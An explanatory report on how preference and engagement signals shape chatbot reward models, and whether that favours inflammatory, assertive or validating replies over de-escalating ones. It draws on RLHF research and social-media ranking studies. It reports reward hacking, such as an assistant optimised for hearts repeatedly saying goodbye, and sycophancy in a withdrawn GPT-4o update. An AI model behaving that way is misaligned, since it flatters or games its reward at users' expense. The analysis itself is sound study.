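# Do Reward Models Trained on Engagement and Preference Data Favour Inflammatory or Assertive Replies?

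## How user behaviour and human choices become a reward model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn in two broad stages. In the first, called pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The model then writes fluently but tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including abuse and prejudice. In the second stage, developers train it to make some kinds of reply more likely and others less likely. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant method at this stage. People judge sample replies, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and developers train the chatbot to write replies that the second model rates highly.

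That second model is the reward model. It takes in a conversation and a candidate reply and outputs a single number, the reply's score. Developers want it because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good reply, but most people can say which of two replies they like better.

The approval that a reward model predicts can come from two kinds of record. In a deliberate comparison, a person is asked which reply is better and chooses one or gives a rating. An engagement signal is behaviour that a developer counts as approval: the user sends another message, writes at length, upvotes, or comes back the next day. Either kind might teach a chatbot to provoke people, or to sound surer than it should, at the expense of replies that would calm a dispute. Judging whether this happens requires knowing what goes into a reward model and what developers do with the score.

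### From a choice to a score

The basic unit of comparison data is the preference pair, which consists of two replies to the same prompt and a label marking the one a person preferred. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One reply names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the reply about scattering, so it is labelled as the preferred one.

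To turn many such choices into scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies, and σ, the sigmoid function, converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If reply A scores one point more than reply B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), so the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same result as scores of 1 and 0.

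The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a number. During training, it scores both replies in a pair, and the penalty is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). This is about 0.31 if the chosen reply scores one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over all the pairs.

Converting human judgements into training labels discards a good deal of information. Annotators often grade how strongly they prefer a reply, on an eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work, but Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that developers still reduce these grades to a win or loss before training. Meta added a margin for strong preferences when it built Llama 2, then removed it for Llama 3 because the gains shrank with scale. The label also records only which reply was preferred, not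 whether it was good, so a wrong or tactless reply can win because the alternative was worse.

### From behaviour to a score

Engagement signals usually apply to a single reply, with no alternative reply for comparison. Developers can still use them to train a reward model. They train a classifier to estimate the probability that a reply in a given conversation will receive the signal, and use that probability as the score.

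Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, built such a model for Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. Their simplest label was 1 if the user sent another message after the reply and 0 if the conversation stopped there. A stricter version required several more messages. They also tried counting a reply as bad if the user pressed the button to regenerate it, and they used star ratings, which the app requested on 5% of replies. A star rating is a deliberate judgement, so one app's data can mix behaviour with deliberate judgements. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) adds the length of the user's next message, on the reasoning that people who do not want to invest in a conversation write less. Some of its labels also require the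 message to express joy or positive sentiment.

Companies often care most about whether users return, but return visits are hard to learn from. Irvine and colleagues define retention on day X as the share of users who come back on the Xth day after their first conversation. Measuring it at day 30 means keeping the same people on the same chatbot for a month, and even then it is unclear which reply brought a user back. Developers therefore look for a quicker signal that correlates with returning. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI assistant can attach to a reply. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy chatting may be more likely both to give hearts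 and to return.

The content of a user's next message can also serve as a label. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model examines software engineers' follow-up messages to a coding assistant. An engineer who rephrases a requirement has, in effect, rejected the previous answer. The pipeline also records whether the engineer's verdict was fair, which few other sources of labels do.

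The main sources differ in what the person was doing when the label came about.

| Source of the label | What the person was doing | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters' comparisons | Reading two replies and choosing one under written instructions | Whether a real user in that situation would agree, and what the reply led to |
| Public arena votes | Putting a question to two chatbots side by side and voting for one, or for a tie | The reason for the vote, and whether the answer held up later |
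| Forum upvotes | Reading a thread and approving some comments in passing | Comments the reader never saw, and whether the vote meant "true", "funny" or "on my side" |
| Thumbs-up and heart buttons | Using a chatbot for some purpose and reacting, unasked, to one reply | Everyone who pressed nothing, and any better reply they might have had |
| Implicit signals (another message, its length, a return visit) | Carrying on, or leaving | Whether the person was pleased, confused or angry, or left because the question was settled |

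In paid comparisons and arena votes, people deliberately choose between replies. The other sources in the table are engagement signals, although a thumbs-up does express a judgement. Forum votes can look like comparisons in a dataset because the builder pairs two comments under the same post and marks the one with more votes as preferred. But perhaps no reader ever compared those two comments, and an older comment has had more time to collect votes.

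Users rarely press feedback buttons. Han and colleagues found hearts on about 0.1% of the assistant's messages, clustered in emotional chat, recommendations and personal writing. To have enough to learn from, they raised the share of hearted replies in their million training examples to 10%. Their reward model therefore learned what users approve of from a small and rather unusual range of the assistant's uses.

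### From a score to the chatbot's replies

Developers can apply the finished reward model without changing the chatbot. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Irvine and colleagues did this at Chai, with n set to four in their early experiments.

Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes replies to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Developers usually maximise the average score minus a penalty:

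average score − β × D_KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The term D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new chatbot's replies have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. With a small β, training can move the replies a long way to raise the score, including into odd kinds of text that the reward model wasn't trained on and where its scores are unreliable.

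In rejection sampling, developers generate several replies to each prompt, keep the best one, and train the chatbot to imitate the replies they kept. Direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a one-stage alternative. The preference pairs are the same, so a bias in the labels can still reach the chatbot.

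### Why a reply won goes unrecorded

In the example about the sky, the winning reply was more accurate. It was also longer, more formal and free of filler, and it said "is blue" where the losing reply said "appears blue". The label used in the Bradley-Terry formula shows which reply won but not which of these differences decided it, so any trait that regularly accompanies winning can raise a reply's score, whether or not anybody wanted it.

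A toy calculation shows how selection can amplify a small preference. Suppose that replies which open with a compliment win 60 out of 100 comparisons against replies that are otherwise just as good. The score gap that best fits those results is log(60/40), or about 0.41. Now suppose the chatbot opens half of its candidates with a compliment, and the candidates are otherwise equal. Best-of-4 selection always sends the candidate with the highest score, however narrow the lead, so it will send a compliment unless all four candidates lack one. Raters preferred the compliment 60% of the time, but the chatbot will send one 15 times out of 16, or about 94% of the time. Real candidates differ in many respects at once, and those differences will often outweigh 0.41, so the actual effect should be weaker.

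Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. When they optimised the assistant strongly for predicted hearts, the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not finished.

A reward that developers design for a particular style can also favour features they didn't intend. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a strange rise in ChatGPT's references to goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward scored outputs with creature words above outputs for the same task without them. The habit then spread to replies where the personality was switched off. OpenAI does not state that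 this reward came from human votes, so the case is better evidence about rewards in general than about what people prefer.

Developers know about some of these by-products and remove them by hand. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of Meta's chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes filtering preference pairs by differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model would not rely on either. This works for features that somebody has thought to count, but hostility and unwarranted certainty are harder to count than emojis, and a single score mixes them with everything else. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things reflected in that score, along with the annotator's culture and the interface used to make the choice. One proposed remedy is to rate each quality separately.

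### How current assistants combine the signals

No large assistant is known to be trained on only one kind of label. The fullest official description of how labels are combined is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The withdrawn update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users beyond what the facts support.

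OpenAI also uses user behaviour later, when it decides whether to release a model. It tests the candidate on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. In April 2025 those results were good, and the company launched the model although some expert testers felt that something was off. Engagement can therefore influence which chatbot people get even if no reward model is trained on it.

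Meta's researchers have published the weights they gave to different rewards. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and predicted hearts 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version. The helpfulness and safety scores came from reward models trained on expert annotators' labels. Nie and colleagues likewise made a preference model the main reward and gave models of user behaviour a supporting role, because behaviour is noisy, whereas a team can curate comparisons. They tested predictions of several signals, including hearts and whether the user would continue within ten minutes. They kept only the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up, and used them to select examples for rejection sampling.

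Meta's annotators compared replies deliberately, but their task was to rank them by how engaging they were. Deliberate comparisons can therefore still serve engagement, if that is what the developer asks raters to judge.

Other laboratories disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, confirms that paid workers still help improve the models through "preference selection", but does not say how much weight each training signal receives. Lambert adds that the balance between human labels and labels from other AI models is unknown for the latest systems.

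Teams without the money to collect their own labels often use an existing reward model. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which anyone can download. For reinforcement learning, the Rufus-Air developers took prompts from HH-RLHF, a well-known public preference dataset, but did not use its human choices. The reward at that stage came from the Skywork model's scores and a length penalty that the developers added.

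## Inflammatory, assertive, validating and de-escalating replies

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a colleague, Tom, has taken credit for a report the user wrote. The user is furious and plans to expose Tom by posting the drafts in a company-wide chat. The chatbot's reply could be wrong in several different ways, and training might encourage some of them and not others.

An inflammatory reply adds hostility, blame or provocation, towards the user or a third party. An assertive reply, whatever its tone, states its content as certain, without hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure, but". A validating reply endorses the user's view of who is right. A de-escalating reply lowers hostility while leaving the substance of the dispute open to discussion. Each reply below has one of these properties and, as far as possible, none of the others.

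| Kind | Reply to the furious user |
|---|---|
| Inflammatory | "I don't know who wrote what, but Tom sounds like a snake. It might be fun to watch him squirm." |
| Assertive | "Posting the drafts will get you a meeting with HR. It will not get you the credit." |
| Validating | "I think you're probably right. From what you describe, the report seems to be your work and the credit should be yours." |
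| De-escalating | "That sounds infuriating. Perhaps ask Tom how the report came to be presented as his before you post anything. You'll still have the drafts if his answer isn't good enough." |

Real replies mix these properties. "Tom stole your work, he's a snake, and everyone deserves to know" is inflammatory, assertive and validating at once. If a rater preferred it to a milder reply, the preference label would not show which of the three appealed to them.

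Some of these qualities are harder to combine. A reply that endorses the whole accusation treats as settled a question that a de-escalating reply leaves open, and a reply that calls Tom a snake can hardly lower hostility towards him. Assertiveness can be combined with any of the other qualities. For example, "Talk to Tom before you post" is both assertive and de-escalating. Plain instructions for exporting the report's edit history would be neither inflammatory nor de-escalating, so a chatbot that has learned to avoid provocation hasn't necessarily learned to calm anyone.

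### Acknowledging a feeling and endorsing an accusation

A chatbot can acknowledge a user's anger without endorsing the user's accusation. If a user accuses Tom of stealing their work, "That sounds infuriating" can be true whatever Tom did, but "Tom stole your work" depends on evidence the chatbot hasn't seen. In *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) make this distinction by instructing a chatbot to "Validate emotions, not attacks on others."

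*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots under social pressure, describes a case much like Tom's. A team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help drafting a complaint. A good reply can recognise the frustration and still point out that a missed deadline doesn't establish intent. A reply would fail if it ignored the frustration or called the team lead "traumatized".

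In ordinary use, "validation" covers both acknowledgement and endorsement, which has made it hard to measure. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for flattery in personal advice, uses a language model to mark replies as emotionally validating. The model's instructions list both sympathy, such as "I'm sorry to hear this", and respect for the user's "perspective or self-view".

Pulipaka and colleagues tested what this validation scorer detects. They had a chatbot write two replies to each of 50 requests for advice, with the same warm opening and the same reasoning but different conclusions. One request came from a parent who wouldn't let the grandparents hold a newborn because they had refused flu shots, but who gave priority to relatives who had only tried to get vaccinated. Both replies sympathised, but one advised applying a single rule to everyone and the other called the grandparents selfish.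 The scorer flagged all 50 replies with a warranted conclusion and 48 of the 50 that simply took the user's side, while Pulipaka and colleagues' own judge flagged none of the former and 48 of the latter. They designed the replies to differ in exactly the respect their judge is meant to detect, so the test favours that judge, but it still shows that a score for warmth can't be used to measure endorsement.

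A more direct test of endorsement presents the same conflict twice, once from each side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes this test, which also comes from ELEPHANT. If the chatbot tells both parties they are in the right, its verdict depends on who is asking rather than on the facts. Tom's account of the report would make a good second prompt.

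### What de-escalation involves

Nonviolent Communication, a method that mediators and therapists use, separates blame from information. *Words Like Knives* (Shen, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) lists its five kinds of harmful speech: moral judgements of a person, comparisons that cause guilt or resentment, denials of responsibility, demands, and talk of what someone deserves. Calling Tom a snake is a moral judgement, and saying that he has earned a public humiliation is talk of what he deserves. The method's alternatives are neutral observations, feelings, needs, concrete requests and expressions of empathy. With the chatbot's help, the user might write to Tom without giving up any part of their claim: "You presented my analysis and my name wasn't on it. I was upset, because I need this work to count in my review. Would you tell the team I wrote it?"

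*EmoS* (2026), a framework for emotional intelligence in voice assistants, also calls for a particular order, in which replies first steady the user's emotion and then turn quickly to the problem, in a tone that is neither heated nor mechanical. This specification for test dialogues reflects what the designers wanted and doesn't establish that the order works.

*Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026) describes bots that replied in Reddit threads using seven strategies, six of them from Blake and Mouton's 1964 work on conflict in organisations. One strategy, smoothing, used empathetic statements and positive language. Another used orders such as "stop fighting in here". Either might reduce the insults, but an order to stop also shuts down the discussion, so it meets only half of the definition of a de-escalating reply. Telling the furious user to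 drop the matter has the same defect.

### Hard cases

A reply can be assertive without being inflammatory or overconfident. Suppose the edit history shows that Tom wrote half the report, and the chatbot replies, "No, Tom wrote the second half." The user may not enjoy reading this, but the edit history justifies the chatbot's certainty.

Bluntness may not be a good way to handle a furious person. Pulipaka and colleagues had a chatbot write 200 replies, without sympathy or hedging, to people seeking advice or support. Their judge found unwarranted agreement or praise in only 6.5% of the replies, but marked 56.5% as failing to respond properly to what the person had shared. In one reply, the chatbot told someone who wanted help with a short temper to "Stop treating your comprehension speed as the standard for everyone else." That may be fair, but it blames a person who came for help, which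 makes it at least mildly inflammatory.

A calm, courteous reply can still be wrong. If a chatbot says that company policy allows staff to post drafts in the chat when the policy forbids it, a user who believes it could lose their job. A measure of hostility would not detect the error, and a measure of certainty would score the reply the same as an equally confident true one, so someone has to check the facts to tell them apart.

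A user who types "roast me" is asking for insults. These add no hostility if both sides treat them as a game, so the reply's label depends on the conversation around it. If the furious user asks for a roast of Tom to post at work, the same insults are inflammatory because Tom hasn't agreed to be roasted.

A refusal such as "I won't help write a post that names Tom, but I can help with a message to your manager" may well irritate the user. It isn't inflammatory because it contains no hostility or blame, whereas "a decent person wouldn't ask" would be. The definition depends on what the reply contains because almost any reply can annoy someone. De-escalation is harder to judge from the text alone, since a soothing reply can fail to soothe. A rater who sees only one reply can therefore record only an attempt to de-escalate.

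A validating reply is sometimes better than a de-escalating one, because a user's anger can be entirely justified. When a user says their partner hits them, a chatbot is right to reply, "He had no right to hit you, and it isn't your fault," which is both validating and assertive. Sun and colleagues tell the chatbot that its role is not to judge who is right, which suits a quarrel over credit far better than a case of abuse. Pulipaka and colleagues count it as a failure when a chatbot refuses to agree with a user whose own evidence shows they are right.

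A single message often doesn't show which situation the chatbot is in. Shen and colleagues gave 91 people simulated conversations between friends, relatives or partners, with a background story that put one character in either a good or a bad light. People who had read the unfavourable story rated that character as a more problematic communicator in the same conversation, by about half a standard deviation. The language models they tested, which are now old, made poor use of the stories. When LLaMA-4 had to pick out harmful turns, adding the unfavourable story cut its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, from 53 to 37 out of 100.

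### Measuring hostility and respect

Researchers usually need an automatic measure to score thousands of replies. The standard one for hostility has been Perspective API, a classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make others leave the conversation. Applying this definition partly depends on predicting whether people will leave, and it is disputed whether hostility drives people away or keeps them talking.

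Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, review 241 papers that use or study Perspective and find several problems that matter for chatbots. It scores a text in isolation, so it can't distinguish a requested roast from an attack. It scores only the first 501 characters, so a long reply could become abusive after that point without affecting its score. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, after which nobody will be able to rerun the older measurements.

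Toxicity classifiers in general are poor at detecting politely worded blame. "With respect, a person of integrity would have credited you, and colleagues have a right to know whom they are dealing with" contains no rude words but invites the whole company to despise Tom. *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity* (2020) started with a classifier that recognised 1% of veiled offences, which include condescension, and raised this to 51% at best. The gap hasn't closed since. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), toxicity classifiers gave ableist comments an average score of 2.46, compared with 7.07 from disabled people. Language models came close to disabled people's ratings when the bias was explicit but struggled when it was implicit.

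A reply can also be hostile by agreeing with a hostile remark. If the user calls Tom a parasite and the chatbot answers "Yes, exactly", the reply is harmless on its own. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) therefore had people label both whether a reply was offensive and whether it agreed with earlier remarks in a Reddit thread. One of the chatbots they studied was DialoGPT, an early model whose developers had filtered offensive phrases out of its training data. Only 3.35% of its offensive replies contained profanity.

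Perspective also scores "bridging" attributes, which are meant to identify speech that helps people talk across a divide. A respectful comment shows appreciation or acknowledges another person's validity, and a compassionate one shows concern for someone's feelings. Nuance means including several points of view, and reasoning means making specific points without disrespect or provocation. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) applied these scores to chatbot replies from nearly 8,000 conversations. Nuance and reasoning overlapped so much that the researchers had to merge them, so attributes with different names may not measure different things. The scores also don't show who receives the respect or compassion, which may go to the user but not to another person the reply discusses.

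### Language models as judges

A language model can judge a reply in the context of the whole exchange. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show a judge model two replies to the same prompt and ask which has more of a given trait. Their 40 traits include "makes more confident statements", "agrees more with the user", "reinforces user's anger more" and "is more offensive". These roughly cover assertive, validating and inflammatory replies, but none of the 40 covers de-escalation.

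To find out whether people favour a trait, they compare the judge's choices with human raters' preferences:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

strength = κ × relevance

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the two sets of choices agree, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, which is 0.5 in this setup. Relevance is the share of pairs with a usable choice. For example, if raters prefer the more confident reply in 60% of the pairs where the judge picks one as more confident, κ is 0.2. If the judge picks one in only half of all pairs, the strength is 0.1.

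Multiplying by relevance hides rare traits. When Findeis and colleagues used the same method to compare chatbots on 500 prompts, "reinforces user's anger more" scored 0.00 for every Claude and GPT model under both judges. That could just mean few of the prompts came from angry people.

Confidence is hard to judge even when it does vary. Two human annotators agreed on which reply was more confident in only 67% of the cases where both saw a difference, compared with 89% for verbosity. The choice of judge model can also reverse the result. Relative to GPT-4o, GPT-5.1-Chat scored −0.12 for confident statements when Gemini-2.5-Flash was the judge and +0.44 when Claude-Haiku-4.5 was.

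### Counting hedges

A word list avoids that problem, since it gives the same count every time. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts hedges such as "perhaps", "might" and "unclear", and boosters such as "clearly" and "definitely". It ignores a hedge or booster if a negation appears in the three words before it, so "not clearly" doesn't count as confidence.

Counting hedges gives only a rough guide to how certain a text sounds. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) had people rate the certainty of scientific findings and found a correlation of 0.55 between the ratings and the number of hedges, which accounts for about 30% of the variation. One of their examples, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", is plainly uncertain but contains no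 listed hedge.

Readers take an unhedged sentence as less than completely certain. In examples from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five raters scored the confidence of a flat statement about where two people first met between 70 and 85 out of 100. A sentence with "I'm positive" scored 85 to 95, and one with "might have been" scored 45 to 65.

Hedge words can also leave a decision to the user, as in "You might ask Tom first," which expresses no doubt about any fact. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a chatbot phrase correct advice as suggestions, ELEPHANT's scorer for indirectness flagged all 50 replies. The de-escalating reply to the furious user also says "perhaps" to leave the decision to them, so a study that counts hedges may record tact as doubt.

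## Why engagement might reward provocation

The worry that engagement signals will make chatbots provocative comes largely from social media, where companies have long ranked posts by the reactions they expect. Applied to chatbots, the argument has four premises:

1. Provocative replies draw more of the behaviour that developers count, such as another message from the user.
2. The label records that behaviour and not the motive, so an angry message counts the same as a grateful one.
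3. A reward model learns whatever predicts the label.
4. When developers optimise a chatbot against that reward model, provocative replies become more common.

An example with invented numbers shows how these premises fit together. Suppose 100 people who are furious with a colleague receive a reply that calls him a snake. Seventy write back, 30 because they enjoyed the reply and 40 to object to it. Another 100 people receive a calmer reply and 60 write back, 50 of them because it helped. A classifier trained to predict whether the user will send another message would score the insult at 0.7 and the calmer reply at 0.6, so best-of-n selection would send the insult even though it pleased fewer people. If only 50 people had answered the insult, it would have sent the calmer reply. The last three premises describe a mechanism that amplifies whichever kind of reply gets more responses, and the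 first premise is that provocative replies get more.

Most of the evidence on how people respond to provocation, and why, comes from posts that people wrote for other people.

### Facebook's points for comments and emojis

In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that it expected people to discuss. Mosseri (2018), who ran the company's News Feed at the time, gave a friend's request for advice and a much-discussed news article as examples in *Bringing People Closer Together*. He said Facebook would keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting.

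Documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021 show how the company scored engagement. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that a like earned one point, a reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry" earned five, and a comment with at least about five different words earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the total for how well the people involved knew each other. Before that adjustment, 20 furious comments of that length counted as much as 600 likes.

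The company had surveyed more than 69,000 people about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Those surveyed cared more about who was responding than about the type of response. But as the researcher Jenna Burrell pointed out to Metz, the document doesn't mention asking anyone about the content of the posts or comments.

Facebook's emoji reactions illustrate the problem with motives. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, once encouraged a user to press "angry" to signal dislike. Merrill and Oremus (2021) point out in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that doing so would make Facebook show similar posts more often. Metz also quotes an employee's warning that people in Myanmar took "haha" on a serious post as an insult. At the time, "haha" carried the same weight as every other reaction.

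The documents are less conclusive on whether provocation draws more engagement. A November 2018 memo reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the pattern extended to other publishers. This is a correlation, and a post that reaches more people will tend to get both more clicks and more negative comments. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a Polish party whose social media team estimated that the new ranking had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80% negative. The party had an obvious reason to blame Facebook for its own tactics, but if the estimate is right, it learned to produce whatever scored well, as the fourth premise predicts a chatbot will.

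The magazine Reason (2021) objected that headlines about Facebook awarding points for anger omitted that "love" reactions had the same weight as "angry" ones and were about 25 times as common, with 11 billion clicks a week against 429 million. The strong feeling that the formula rewarded was therefore usually affection. Still, these totals don't show which posts benefited. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook's data scientists found angry reactions to be much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news, so those reactions could matter a great deal there despite being a small share overall.

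Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" emoji in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook adjusted other weights in the same period, so this cut may not explain the whole result. If the result holds, a company can stop rewarding anger without losing engagement, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the first premise.

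Facebook disputed the press coverage. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations", and a spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That may well be true, but a formula can favour angry posts even if it did not cause those divisions.

### What Twitter's ranking selected and what users wanted

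An outside audit of Twitter (now X) gives clearer evidence than leaked memos, which are patchy. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown the user, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from, and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

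*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) had already found that posts attacking political opponents get more engagement, but it reports only correlations. Some of that engagement could come from people who follow angry accounts. The comparison with recent tweets let Milli and colleagues check whether the ranking added hostility beyond what users had chosen to follow.

It did. The averages below come from the supplement to the 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues.

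| Measure | Most recent tweets | Engagement-ranked tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Share expressing hostility to a political out-group | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Anger expressed by the author (0 = "not at all") | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Whether users wanted such tweets (yes = 1, indifferent = 0, no = −1) | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| The same question, political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The ranking increased expressed anger by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and by 0.75 among political ones. Users wanted the engagement-ranked political tweets slightly less than the recent ones, although Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. So users' behaviour and stated wishes differed over politics, as the second premise implies. The difference was small, and on average users still wanted the political tweets that the ranking chose.

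The audit supports the first premise less directly. Twitter's ranking system predicted about ten kinds of behaviour, from retweeting a tweet to staying on it for two minutes, and hostile tweets evidently got high combined scores. Those scores could partly reflect things that often accompany hostility, such as a famous author or a dramatic news event. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

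Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets each reader had rated by whether the reader had said they wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry and less hostile than those Twitter had picked. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

Asking people what they want may therefore fail to remove hostility that they agree with. Even without any engagement signal, someone furious with a colleague might deliberately give a high rating to a reply that insults that person. Milli and colleagues got a better result when they kept the users' ratings but broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets. Their users had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to prefer. Another approach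 is to reward posts that people on opposite sides both approve of.

### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

A more direct way to test whether provocation holds people's attention is to remove it. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) had 742 people install a browser extension that tracked their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from about half of them, chosen at random and not notified, and continued for six weeks. It hid any text that a classifier scored above 0.3, a score that roughly means three in ten human raters would call the text toxic. This removed 6.6% of the content and cut average toxicity by 73%.

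People engaged less. A combined index of time, posts, clicks and other activity fell by 0.054 standard deviations. The results varied by platform:

| Outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per day | −1.3 minutes (9.2%) | No significant change | −0.6 minutes (6.8%) |
| Posts and comments the platform offered, including hidden ones | −23% | No significant change | No significant change |
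| Separate visits per day | No significant change | −1.4 | −0.9 |

With toxic comments hidden, people spent less time on two of the three platforms and visited the third less often. If toxic comments drove people away, as Jigsaw's definition implies, hiding them should have had the opposite effect. People also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.

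This is the best causal evidence for the first premise, but the effect is small considering how much toxicity the extension removed. On Twitter, the extension also hid the replies that followed a toxic reply in a thread, so users lost some ordinary conversation. Hiding took a median of about 0.4 seconds. The AEA RCT Registry's *Perception of browser extension* (2026) describes a follow-up trial of whether such delays affect people's experience, and pilot evidence suggests they don't.

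In a survey experiment with 4,120 people, participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, although they earned nothing for doing so. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues attribute this to curiosity. When asked how much money they would need to read similar posts in future, participants seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive. Profanity made no clear difference to the amount, and people found the profane post more entertaining than its milder counterpart. People may therefore click on posts they would pay to avoid as well as on posts they enjoy.

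Not every experiment has found that reducing hostility lowers engagement. Milli and colleagues cite a study by Piccardi and others in which moving hostile political posts further down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce liking or sharing. The two experiments differ in what they removed and what they counted, so both results could be right. Together they suggest that hostility modestly raises some kinds of engagement in some places.

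### A reply is different from a like

Whether engagement rewards provocation depends largely on which behaviour a company counts. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held in autumn 2024, such as tradition or caring, with the values expressed in the posts they engaged with. The comparison used a correlation, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of values matched perfectly.

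| Behaviour | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People reposted and liked posts that fitted their values, but their replies had almost no relation to those values. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The ranking therefore gave most weight to replies, which were least informative about what people valued.

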